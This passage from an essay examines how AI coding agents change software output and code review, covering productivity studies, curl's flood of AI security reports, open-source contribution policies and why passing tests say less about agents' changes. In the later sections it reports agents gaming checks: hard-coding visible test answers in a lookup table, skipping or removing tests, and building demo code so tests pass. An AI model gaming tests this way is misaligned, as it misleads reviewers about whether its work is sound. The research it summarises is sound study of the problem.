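| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and submit a pull request. The paper's best-known figures, a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases, come from adding up the rows for different tools. No single group of developers experienced those increases, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users adopted agents in 2025. The 30% figure also excludes any separate effect of autonomous agents, because they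 can't publish releases themselves.

All these figures are averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although together they make only 11% more commits. This matters because the gains were largest among the least active developers. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active.

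### Why the fall along the chain doesn't single out review

The researchers counted pull requests when developers created them, before anyone else had reviewed them, so the table does not measure how much output code review holds back. With autocomplete, the effect falls from 228% for lines of code to 11% for pull requests and 10% for releases, so almost all of the fall happens before review.

With supervised agents, most of the fall also comes before submission, from 741% to 65%. Developers' own checking of the agent's work may explain some of this, but they also have to decide what to build and fit the pieces together. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also write longer code than a person would for the same result, which would inflate the line count.

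The fall from 65% for pull requests to 20% for releases happens after submission, so slow review could explain some of it, but there are at least two other explanations. Releases are bundles of changes, and a team that publishes one every Friday will keep doing so even if each contains three times as much new code. The rows also don't cover the same people, because the researchers could only measure growth in releases for developers who had published one shortly before adopting AI. Of the 57,377 people who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, only 7,335 had done so.

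Merged pull requests have followed a different trend from releases. The number merged each month in public GitHub projects grew steadily from 2019 to 2024, then rose much faster in early 2025. So review hasn't kept merges at their previous level in public projects. These totals don't show whether anyone inspected the changes, and a project with one developer may have nobody else to inspect them.

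The elasticity of 0.25 has the same limitation. Demirer and colleagues obtained it from the autocomplete figures alone, by choosing the elasticity and weight that best reproduced the fall from lines of code to releases. They assumed both values were the same at every stage. The result therefore describes how poorly extra code substitutes for all the human work that follows it, most of which takes place before a pull request exists. They call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have measured how software production works.

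The model also fits agents poorly. With the same two values, a 741% increase in lines of code should raise the number of files changed by about 58%, but the actual increase was 187%. The researchers attribute the gap to agents helping with later stages too. If so, 0.25 overstates how tightly output is limited for teams that use agents, at least up to submitting a pull request.

Software that gets through every stage may still fail to attract users because people don't want it or can't find it, and faster code review would not fix that. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

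### Why agents' changes can both wait longer and merge faster

The studies above compare companies or developers before and after they adopted AI. Other data compare agents' pull requests directly with people's, and the results seem to conflict.

LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams, looked at 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers at 253 organisations. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others did. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. Weaker organisations merged 37% of agents' pull requests in that time.

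These figures come from LinearB, a vendor that sells a product meant to solve the problem they describe. But its explanation is plausible. When an agent submits a change by itself, there may be no person who feels responsible for getting it reviewed. LinearB divides the time a change takes into coding, waiting for a reviewer to start, review, and waiting for release after the merge. A change without an owner could wait a long time for a reviewer even if it would take only a few minutes to inspect.

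The same data show that developers who used AI on at least three quarters of their coding days merged 96% more changes per week than a year earlier. Those who didn't use it merged 3.6% fewer. ETN notes that this doesn't prove AI caused the whole difference. Developers with a lot of code to write have more reason to use AI heavily.

Comparisons in open-source repositories can show the opposite, with agents' pull requests merging faster than people's. Both results could be correct, even for the same set of changes, because time to merge excludes changes that were never merged.

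Suppose agents submit 100 pull requests. Sixty are small fixes that a developer asked for, checks immediately and merges within an hour. The other forty have no owner and wait ten days for a reviewer, who merges ten and rejects thirty. People also submit 100, and reviewers deal with each one after a day, merging 90. The typical merged change from an agent is merged within an hour, compared with a day for one from a person. But the average wait across all submitted changes, merged or not, is about four days for agents and one day for people.

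The choice of tasks and projects can have a similar effect. Developers may give agents simple jobs, such as correcting documentation, that anyone could review quickly. The owner of a personal project can also merge an agent's change without asking anyone, while the same change would have to wait at a company that requires a colleague's approval. If the open-source sample contains many personal projects and the company sample contains none, agents will look faster in the open-source sample, whatever the quality of their code.

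Measured time to merge can also depend on when an agent opens the pull request. GitHub's autonomous agent works in a draft pull request and notifies the developer when it has finished, as Demirer and colleagues describe, while OpenAI's Codex can complete a task before returning it as a pull request. If a study measures from the creation of the pull request, the time to merge includes the time GitHub's agent spends writing code but not the time Codex spends.

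A fairer comparison would use changes of similar size and purpose within the same project, measure time from when each was ready for review, and include those that were never merged. Chen and Stratton avoid some of these problems by measuring all the pull requests at a company, whether people or agents wrote them. Their estimates therefore include any delay that agents' changes cause to people's changes in the same queue, which comparing the two kinds of pull request would miss.

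## Why cheap proposals multiply, and how projects ration them

An author deciding whether to submit a change weighs her own effort against what she hopes to gain. She has no reason to count the reviewer's time, because it isn't hers. When a change took a day to write, that effort kept many weak ideas out of the queue. Now that agents do the writing, projects, especially open-source ones that accept changes from strangers, need other ways to limit what reaches their reviewers.

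### The author's calculation

In a simple model, an author submits a pull request if

chance of acceptance × benefit > drafting cost

Suppose an accepted change is worth $200 to its author, and each review takes $60 of a reviewer's time whether or not the reviewer accepts the change. Authors have 100 ideas, whose chances of acceptance are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If drafting costs $100, only ideas with a chance above 100/200, or 50%, are worth submitting. If an agent cuts the drafting cost to $2, the threshold falls to 1%.

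| For every 100 ideas | Drafting costs $100 | Drafting costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 50 | 99 |
| Mean chance of acceptance | 0.75 | About 0.5 |
| Changes accepted | 37.5 | 50 |
| Total cost of review | $3,000 | $5,940 |
| Review cost per accepted change | $80 | $119 |

The extra 49 pull requests lead to 12.5 more accepted changes and cost $2,940 to review. Each additional accepted change therefore costs about $235 to review, which is more than the $200 the author gains from it. Cheap drafting still produces a net gain because authors save about $4,800 on drafting, but none of that saving goes to the reviewers who do the extra work.

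Each pull request leaves the reviewer with $60 of unpaid work in both cases, but agents removed the expense that limited how often authors could impose that cost. If authors had to pay for the review too, they would submit only ideas with a chance above 62/200, or 31%, even with an agent.

Each author's submission also delays everyone else's, and she doesn't bear that burden either. Suppose the authors have ten ideas a day and the reviewers can inspect ten changes a day. If easier drafting raises submissions from 5 a day to 9.9, the average time to review rises from 0.2 days to 10, according to the queueing formula used earlier.

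The model also shows why smaller rewards may deter few people. When drafting costs $100, cutting the benefit from $200 to $100 stops every submission. When drafting costs $2, authors still submit 98% of their ideas after the same cut, down from 99%.

Real authors often don't know how likely their changes are to be accepted, and some greatly overestimate their chances. Agents can also suggest ideas, which increases the number of possible submissions, and better agents can make each submission more likely to be good. Authors may also submit changes for reasons that have little to do with the software, such as adding a contribution to a résumé or meeting a target, like the developers whose chief technology officer told them to merge twice as many pull requests.

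### What the effort used to show

When drafting a change took effort, reviewers could also infer from a plausible fix that its author probably understood the code and cared about the result. For example, a developer who knows the online shop's checkout code might fix the gift-card fault in an afternoon, while a stranger might need a week. If the fix is worth two days' work to each of them, only the developer who knows the code will write it.

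Economists call this a signal. It works only if it is easier to produce for people who have the quality in question than for people who don't. With an agent, the developer and the stranger can both produce a fix in a few minutes, so the reviewer can no longer tell from the fix which of them sent it.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that review in open-source projects used to be manageable partly because a plausible contribution required sustained effort and knowledge of the project. The paper also includes accounts from maintainers, who run these projects and decide what to merge. One mentor said that newcomers' patches used to reveal what had confused them, but that text from a language model now hides it. Reviewers can't easily teach newcomers without seeing what they have misunderstood.

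Other signs of care have become easy to produce too. According to Stenberg's weekly note of December 27, 2025, AI makes nearly every security report longer than it needs to be, and one ran to 736 lines. Some contributors have submitted AI-generated screenshots of features that didn't exist.

### curl's flood of security reports

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Most of what he has written about AI submissions concerns reports of security flaws rather than pull requests, but in both cases anyone can submit one, and the maintainers have to examine it before they can accept or reject it.

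Stenberg reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that curl was receiving about two security reports a week. Roughly 20% were AI "slop", and only 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people usually half an hour each, but sometimes up to three hours, and some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

Even at the low end, a report took 1.5 hours of the team's time. At the earlier rate of about one genuine report in six, the team spent about nine hours for each real vulnerability, and at one in twenty it spent thirty. As in the model, each useful result took more time even though each review took no longer.

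Stenberg tried several deterrents. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Finally, curl ended its payments for reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). By July 2025, it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

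The bad reports then largely disappeared, but the total number went up. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report involved AI and that 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to his post *The pressure* (2026). The end of payments may have driven away careless reporters, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so it is impossible to separate the two effects from curl's experience alone.

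At seven reports a week, a 15% success rate gives about one real vulnerability a week, up from one every ten weeks in early 2025. This helps curl's users, but its maintainers have more work because they must fix the flaws as well as check the reports.

In July 2026 the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. They spent some of the time reviewing pull requests that had been waiting and some of it resting (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). No emergency arose, though Stenberg couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited. The queue of pull requests grew during the break and returned to normal afterwards.

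Since October 26, curl has required people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that the policy gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws. He calls it a survival strategy and says more steps may follow.

The next month, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one report was completely wrong. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. Rules that deter careless authors wouldn't have reduced this load much, because 41 of the 45 reports described real problems.

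### How open-source projects have responded

Afroz and colleagues looked for the same pressure in 294 widely used repositories. They projected activity from 2023 and 2024 into 2025 and compared the projection with what happened. Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than projected. The share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 18% below the projection for people who contributed to a project only once, and 3.5% below for people who contributed more than once.

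The author's model predicts both the increase in submissions and the lower acceptance rate. A contributor who plans to come back has a reputation to lose, which could explain why acceptance fell less in that group. But the study has no comparison group, so its estimates include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. The data also end in December 2025, before the change Stenberg noticed in curl's reports.

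The extra volume in this sample came mostly from regular contributors. Across all 294 repositories, they submitted nearly 500 more pull requests a week than expected. One-time contributors submitted about 25 more, or roughly one per repository every twelve weeks, though some projects have received far more than this average.

Projects have nevertheless started writing rules for AI contributions, mostly this year. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found policies in 245 of GitHub's 2,000 most popular repositories and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83% permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 15% forbid it. About two thirds require substantial human involvement, and almost half require authors to disclose their use of AI.

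The policies also describe what maintainers will do about bad submissions, and the researchers counted 188 such measures. The most common was closing the pull request (48%), often without a review, followed by banning the author (21%) and refusing autonomous agents (14%).

Some projects go further. PocketBase, a tool for building the server side of apps, accepts pull requests only from existing collaborators, a restriction it calls temporary and attributes to spam from language models. Outsiders can still open an issue (an entry in the project's public list of problems and requests) and link to their own modified copy of the code, so the maintainers choose what to look at. Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, requires prior discussion and approval of any significant change. Mypy, which checks Python code, closes newcomers' pull requests that are mostly AI-generated with little human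 input.

These rules are still changing. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, of which 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised half of them. Most of the revisions that came with an explanation added stricter or clearer rules, such as requiring proof that a change works. But at least one project replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with instructions for agents.

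### What reviewers want from authors

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how individual reviewers decide whether a change deserves their time, which project policies don't show. The researchers emailed reviewers from repositories where agents submit changes and developers on other established open-source projects. They also advertised on LinkedIn. About 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written.

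The survey asked respondents how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if all the automated tests passed. For simple tidying, 86% were likely to accept a person's change and 74% an AI-written one. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does), at 52% and 20%. Tests may miss a change in rare behaviour after a large reorganisation, so reviewers often rely on the author's understanding.

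The survey probably exaggerates this gap. The question about AI always came second, and its wording put more emphasis on human explanation.

The most common reason reviewers gave for putting off an AI-written change was a vague or generic description, which 65% selected. About half selected missing tests or a very large change with no clear division into parts. Only 8% said they tried to review everything regardless.

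Respondents also rated signs that a newcomer's AI-written change was credible. A professional response to initial feedback was highly influential for 82% and evidence of testing for 81%, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile and 21% for a stated intention to keep contributing. Reviewers seem to trust what the author does during the review more than signs she could produce beforehand.

The researchers call the work an author leaves undone "reviewability debt". It includes explaining why the change is needed, checking it, and saying who will maintain it. Several respondents said it was unfair when the author saves minutes and the reviewer loses an hour. Others said they would review an AI-assisted change as carefully as any other if the author had clearly understood and tested it.

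The reviewers surveyed were more lenient than projects' policies. Asked about a newcomer's change that looked like careless AI output, 56% wanted the author to show that she understood it before they reviewed it, and only 13% would close a change that appeared to be unedited AI output. The researchers suggest that individuals may prefer to give newcomers a chance while overloaded projects adopt stricter rules. They also acknowledge that respondents may overstate their generosity.

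### Asking for more work before submission

The most direct way to make authors bear some of the cost is to require them to review their own changes first. If an honest self-review takes $30 of the author's time, her total cost rises to $32 and the threshold in the model rises from 1% to 16%. The review cost per accepted change falls from $119 to $103. The larger benefit may be that an author who finds problems in her change can fix them or decide not to send it.

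Maintainers can't see whether contributors have reviewed their own code. An agent can tick a box that says a person has read the code, and can write a convincing explanation of it. Stenberg asks people who report vulnerabilities to write a short first paragraph themselves, to test whether they understand the problem. This works for honest reporters, but a careless one can ask a model to write one in plain language. According to Hora and colleagues, 28% of policies forbid AI in communication with the project. Such a rule makes it harder for people who need help with English to take part.

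A conversation is harder to fake than a written statement because the reviewer can ask about something unexpected. But it takes the reviewer's time, and an author can still pass the questions to an agent and send back its answers.

Self-review can also replace independent review instead of preparing for it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40% of agents' pull requests, compared with a comparable figure of 21.5% for people's pull requests. Independent review looks more common for agents' changes than for people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common if she counts as the author. She is responsible for the change, so her approval shouldn't count as independent review.

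Proof of testing is more useful because a reviewer can check it. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends requiring a test that fails on the old code. The gift-card test, for example, should fail until the developer applies her fix.

Agents can produce such proof easily. Stenberg says that a script to reproduce a vulnerability used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". The script no longer shows that the reporter is serious, but maintainers can still run it to see whether the problem is real. In the model, evidence that cut the cost of a review from $60 to $40 would bring the cost per accepted change back to about $79, even if authors submitted as much as before.

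That saving depends on whether the evidence is genuine and relevant. GitHub warns that agents sometimes remove or skip tests to make the rest pass, and even passing tests can leave important behaviour unchecked. A strict testing rule also excludes people who can't run the whole system or don't own the hardware it needs. A newcomer who has found a real fault may not know how to write a test for it.

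### Smaller changes and shared limits

Size limits make authors divide a change into parts that a reviewer can understand. Authors can do this with stacked pull requests, a series of small changes that each build on the one before. GitHub suggests asking for a smaller pull request if the change touches more than five unrelated files or if the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence.

An agent can split a thousand-line change into ten pull requests in a few minutes, but the reviewer still has a thousand lines to read, and may have more work because they have to remember how the parts fit together. Splitting does let the reviewer stop early if the first part shows that the design is wrong. Size limits are hardest on authors whose changes don't divide naturally, and on newcomers who don't yet know where to divide theirs.

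A cap on open pull requests gives authors a different reason to be selective, because a weak submission takes a place that a better one could use. Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent, asks contributors, especially new ones, to have no more than three open at a time. If an author has ten ideas whose chances of acceptance are evenly spread and submits only the best three, their average chance is about 0.82. The review cost per accepted change then falls to $73, which is lower than when drafting cost $100.

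The calculation assumes that the author can tell which of her ideas are best. She can use an agent to help her choose, which would be good for the reviewers. But she can also open more accounts, as the people Stenberg banned could. Caps are easier to enforce inside a company, where each account belongs to a known employee.

A cap of three open pull requests per author doesn't limit the number of authors, so a hundred strangers could still open three hundred. The cap leaves room for a newcomer's first contribution but restricts productive regulars, especially if review is slow. If each pull request waits ten days for review, an author can submit only about two a week.

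### Trust and money

Under a vouching rule, an existing member has to endorse a new contributor before the project will consider her work. The member risks his own reputation, so he has a reason to find out whether she is serious. The terminal program Ghostty uses something like the reverse, a public list, published by its maintainers, of people who have sent bad AI contributions. The list blocks them from contributing again and warns other projects.

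A new account can get around a blocklist but not a vouching rule, because it starts without an endorsement. Agents can still help someone earn an endorsement, since a record of small, useful fixes may be enough to win a member's trust. Afroz and colleagues quote a Reddit user who warned that some people build realistic GitHub profiles to attack software later.

Vouching is hardest on newcomers who don't know anyone in the project, even if their work is excellent. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, only 39% of practitioners said their projects were likely to require verified identity or an endorsement. Research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. A project that excludes them would lose little code at first but would turn away many of the people who might later become maintainers.

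Rules that protect reviewers today can reduce the supply of reviewers later, which Afroz and colleagues call a sustainability trap. Agents also take the easy tasks that projects set aside for beginners. Some policies now forbid AI on those tasks, which preserves them for learning if contributors obey the ban.

A refundable deposit restores the cost in money. The author gets it back if the project accepts her work and loses it otherwise, so she submits if

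chance × benefit > drafting cost + (1 − chance) × deposit

If drafting costs $2 and the benefit is $200, a deposit of $196 restores the old threshold of 50%. For an author with a 50% chance of acceptance, the expected loss from the deposit is $98, the same amount the agent saved her on drafting. A smaller deposit of $60, the cost of one review, sets the threshold at about 24%.

An agent can't avoid a deposit by writing persuasively, but anyone with enough money can pay it. The same sum may be trivial for a company but a week's income for a student in a poorer country. A deposit would also discourage capable newcomers who are unsure of their chances. In 2025, Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl's security reports, but he thought it hostile for an open project and noted that neither curl nor its reporting service had a way to collect one.

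The project would also have to decide which deposits to refund. If it refunded them only for confirmed vulnerabilities, Anthropic's scanner would have lost 40 of its 45 deposits, although 36 of those reports described real bugs.

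## Signs that stand in for reading the code

A reviewer who can't read every change properly can look for signs that a change is probably sound, such as passing tests, a clear description, tidy code, a small change, an author who is usually right, or approval from a colleague or an AI reviewer. Each sign is a proxy, something easy to see that the reviewer uses instead of inspecting the code. Reviewers had good reason to rely on these proxies, because sound changes showed them more often than faulty ones did. Agents can now produce most of them in minutes, whether or not the change is sound.

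### How much a passing test is worth

Tests are the most direct of these signs because they run the code. Suppose 10% of changes at the online shop are faulty, and the tests pass 99% of sound changes and 30% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 891 sound ones and 30 faulty ones pass. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of passing changes that are faulty:

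(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 3%

Passing the tests therefore cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to 3%, which is a good reason to read the change less closely. But an agent can run the tests and keep revising until they pass. Some revisions fix the fault, while others only make the tests pass. Suppose that when the agent stops, 10% of changes are still faulty and 90% of the faulty ones pass.

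| Case | Changes that are faulty | Faulty changes that pass | Passing changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run once | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Agent revises until tests pass | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| The same, with worse code | 20% | 90% | 19% |

The reviewer sees the same green tick in all three cases. In the second case, the tick lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9%.

If every faulty version has an independent 30% chance of passing the tests, 88% of faulty changes pass within six attempts (1 − 0.7^6) and 92% within seven. This can happen even if the agent doesn't cheat or see the tests. Real attempts aren't independent, and a capable agent will repair many faults along the way. If it repaired half of them, only about 5% of passing changes would be faulty. But 5% of all changes would be faulty too, so a pass would still add little information about whether a change is faulty.

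### When passing becomes the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with two older models, which tried to fix real faults in Python projects using tests that AI had generated from the fault reports. The researchers then ran the projects' own tests, which the models hadn't seen.

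Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 229 fixes that passed the generated tests on the first attempt, but 50 of them (22%) were wrong. It then revised the fixes that had failed and got another 22 to pass, of which 14 (64%) were wrong. The faults it failed to fix the first time were probably harder, which would explain some of the difference.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Agents were asked to build whole programs, including a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the automatic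 search kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agents built features that didn't work correctly together, even though each worked on its own. At the shop, gift cards and discount codes might each pass their tests while a discounted gift card gets the wrong price.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) also suggests that crude tampering with tests is uncommon. Across 504 steps of agents' work, no agent marked a test to be skipped, and the agents' versions of the tests never passed where the original tests failed.

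### Tests that come with the change

Reviewers may also take new tests in a change as a sign of care. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 edits that agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak checks of the result or no explicit checks. Such a test might run a gift card purchase without checking the total, so it would pass whatever tax the shop charged. The figure comes from an automatic classifier that agreed with human judges on 87% of a sample.

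*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow code. For most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the unfixed code. This is partly expected, since faster code should give the same results, but only one fix in nine included a performance test.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on developing features in several stages. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 74% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

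These figures imply that the agents' tests passed for about 77% of correct stages and 70% of incorrect ones. The ratio is 1.1, the same as between 99% and 90% in the shop example. The tasks were demanding, and nobody told the agents about mistakes in earlier stages, so the ratio may be better in ordinary work. But an agent that misreads a requirement is likely to make the same mistake in the test as in the code. The researchers examined 60 cases in which an agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the agent had been given the expected behaviour explicitly.

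### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

Even good tests leave out much of what maintainers want from a change. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests for the fault they were meant to fix. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for that rate, METR estimated that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

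The models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so they are well behind current ones. They also couldn't respond to comments and try again, as a human author would, and METR thinks better instructions might have solved many of the problems. Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which the tests didn't cover, so the result doesn't mean that half the patches were faulty.

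### A clear description

A good description used to show that the author understood her change. She couldn't explain why a tax fix was safe for refunds without looking at the refund code. The description also helped the reviewer know what to expect, and agents' descriptions still do that fairly well. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that these descriptions generally match the code.

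In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a clear mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. Their method missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample checked by hand, so the true share is probably higher. The most common problem was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. Projects accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others, so a bad description remains a useful warning.

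A good description is now weak evidence that the author understands the change. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said descriptions lacked needed context less often than before AI-assisted coding, while 20% said more often. But 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often.

Something similar happened to job applications on a freelancing website that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and that employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that among proposals written with the site's tool, the better-tailored ones came from workers who had put in less effort.

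### Tidy code

Clear names and a consistent layout once suggested that the author was careful and knew the project's conventions. Agents write tidy code by default, even when the code is wrong. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, respondents reported no significant change in how often code broke conventions, but 40% said they saw subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% said they saw it less often.

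Tidy code can also duplicate code the project already has. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents' and people's changes differed little in lines added or complexity. They used an AI model to compare each new function with every function already in the project, and recorded the closest match in each pull request. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

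If an agent at the shop writes a second tax function under a different name, a developer may later correct the first and miss the second. Both averages are low, though, so most of the agents' changes probably didn't copy a whole function. The comparison also covers just one project, crewAI, with 617 pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) later found that as projects grow, reviewers have to point to code outside the change more often, for both agents' and people's changes. It found only weak evidence that the rise is steeper for agents.

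Huang and colleagues also used software to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted. The study measured the tone of comments, not approvals, so it doesn't directly support GitHub's claim that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code. It also didn't test whether reviewers were friendlier about the changes with the most duplication. Reviewers may have been calmer because they weren't criticising a colleague's work.

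### Small size

Small changes are easier to read in full and usually affect less of the program, so reviewers had reason to worry less about them. Size is still informative, since in *SpecBench* the gap between visible and hidden test results tended to widen as programs got larger.

But small changes can be wrong too. The human fixes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines, so the agents failed to satisfy maintainers on small jobs. At the shop, an agent could fix the gift-card fault with one line that removes the tax from any order containing a gift card. The change would pass a test that buys only a gift card, but customers could then avoid tax on everything else in the basket by adding a gift card.

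Agents can also split a large change into small ones. So far, though, 60% of respondents in the survey by Newman and colleagues said they met oversized changes more often than before, and 13% said less often. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* suggests also looking at how many files and commits a change involves, since the number of lines alone may not show how widely it spreads.

### The author's record

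Reviewers have long checked trusted colleagues' work less closely, because a record of years of good changes is hard to fake. That record shows how well a developer writes code and knows the system. If an agent wrote her latest change, the reviewer needs to know how carefully she checked it, which her old record may not show. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

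A contributor's record could become more useful again if it covered the changes she submitted with agents, including how many the team later had to revert. It would still go out of date if she switched agents or became too busy to check the agent's work.

### Approval by an AI reviewer or a colleague

AI reviewers are so new that their approval has never had a settled meaning. Its value depends partly on their accuracy and partly on whether they miss the same faults as the tests. In the case where 9% of changes that pass the tests are faulty, if an AI reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones, only about 3% of the changes it approves are faulty. The share stays at around 9% if the reviewer misses the same faults as the tests, or if the author's agent revises the code until the reviewer stops objecting.

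Newman and colleagues recommend that authors revise their changes with an AI reviewer before submitting them. This can improve the code, but it makes that reviewer's final approval less informative, just as passing a test is less informative after repeated attempts. Approval from a different AI reviewer that the author hasn't used would be better evidence.

A colleague's approval used to be a fairly good sign that someone else had read the change. Newman and colleagues interviewed reviewers, some of whom consider how many other people have reviewed a change, and how thoroughly, before deciding whether to look at it themselves. This saves time if the first reviewer read the change. But if he approved it quickly because he expected a second reviewer to read it, and she relies on his approval, the change has two approvals but nobody has read it. This becomes more likely as reviewers get busier.

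### What makes a sign hard to fake

Reviewers have to rely on proxies to some extent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. If another team at his company provided a service for resizing images, he would use it without reading its code unless something went wrong. He is starting to treat agents the same way, but this makes him uncomfortable because agents, unlike human teams, aren't accountable for their work and can't earn a reputation. Careful reading isn't fully reliable either. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

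A sign is hard to fake when the easiest way to produce it is to do the work properly. Tests come closer to this if the author can't see or alter them, because an agent can't hard-code the answers to tests it has never seen. GitHub also advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the checks, such as lowering the share of code that tests must cover, unless the author can justify it.

Hiding the tests' code isn't enough if the agent can keep running the tests. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (*Building to the Test*, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table as a library of components that other programs can reuse. In 12 runs, the agents could run 222 tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. In 11 of those runs, the finished work passed at least 221.

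But in seven of the 12, the agent had put some of the required behaviour into a demonstration program, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused. The tests could check only the demonstration, so they passed. Agents without access to the tests built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the tests.

A team could instead hold back some tests and run them once, after the agent has finished. In the shop example, if these tests were as good as the original ones and covered different cases, a faulty change would again have only a 30% chance of passing them. If the change failed a test and the team told the agent why, that test would be less useful the next time. The team would therefore need new cases, which a program could generate. For each change, it might create hundreds of random baskets and check that the tax on each equals the sum of the tax on its items.

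The tests also have to cover what users will do with the program. Zhao and colleagues gave agents extra visible tests that combined several features. For a database program, this reduced the gap between results on visible and hidden tests from 35 percentage points to 9, but for the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points. More tests can show an agent what it has overlooked, but they don't help much if it can't build the program properly.

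Somebody also has to know what to test. At the shop, that means knowing how refunds, discounts and gift cards should interact, which is the same knowledge a good reviewer needs. But once that person has written the test, it can check every later change to the checkout.

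## How reviewers come to approve with less inspection

Reviewers who trust passing tests and a clear description still have to decide how much of the code to read. Over several months they can come to read much less without choosing to lower their standards, because each shortcut makes sense at the time and any harm it does tends to appear later.

### How one quick approval becomes a habit

Suppose a reviewer at the online shop has six changes waiting at four in the afternoon. One is a colleague's 300-line change to the order history page. The tests pass, and the colleague can't start her next task until someone approves the change. The reviewer can approve it with one click. To object, he would have to find a fault, explain it and then read her revised version, so he skims the change and approves it.

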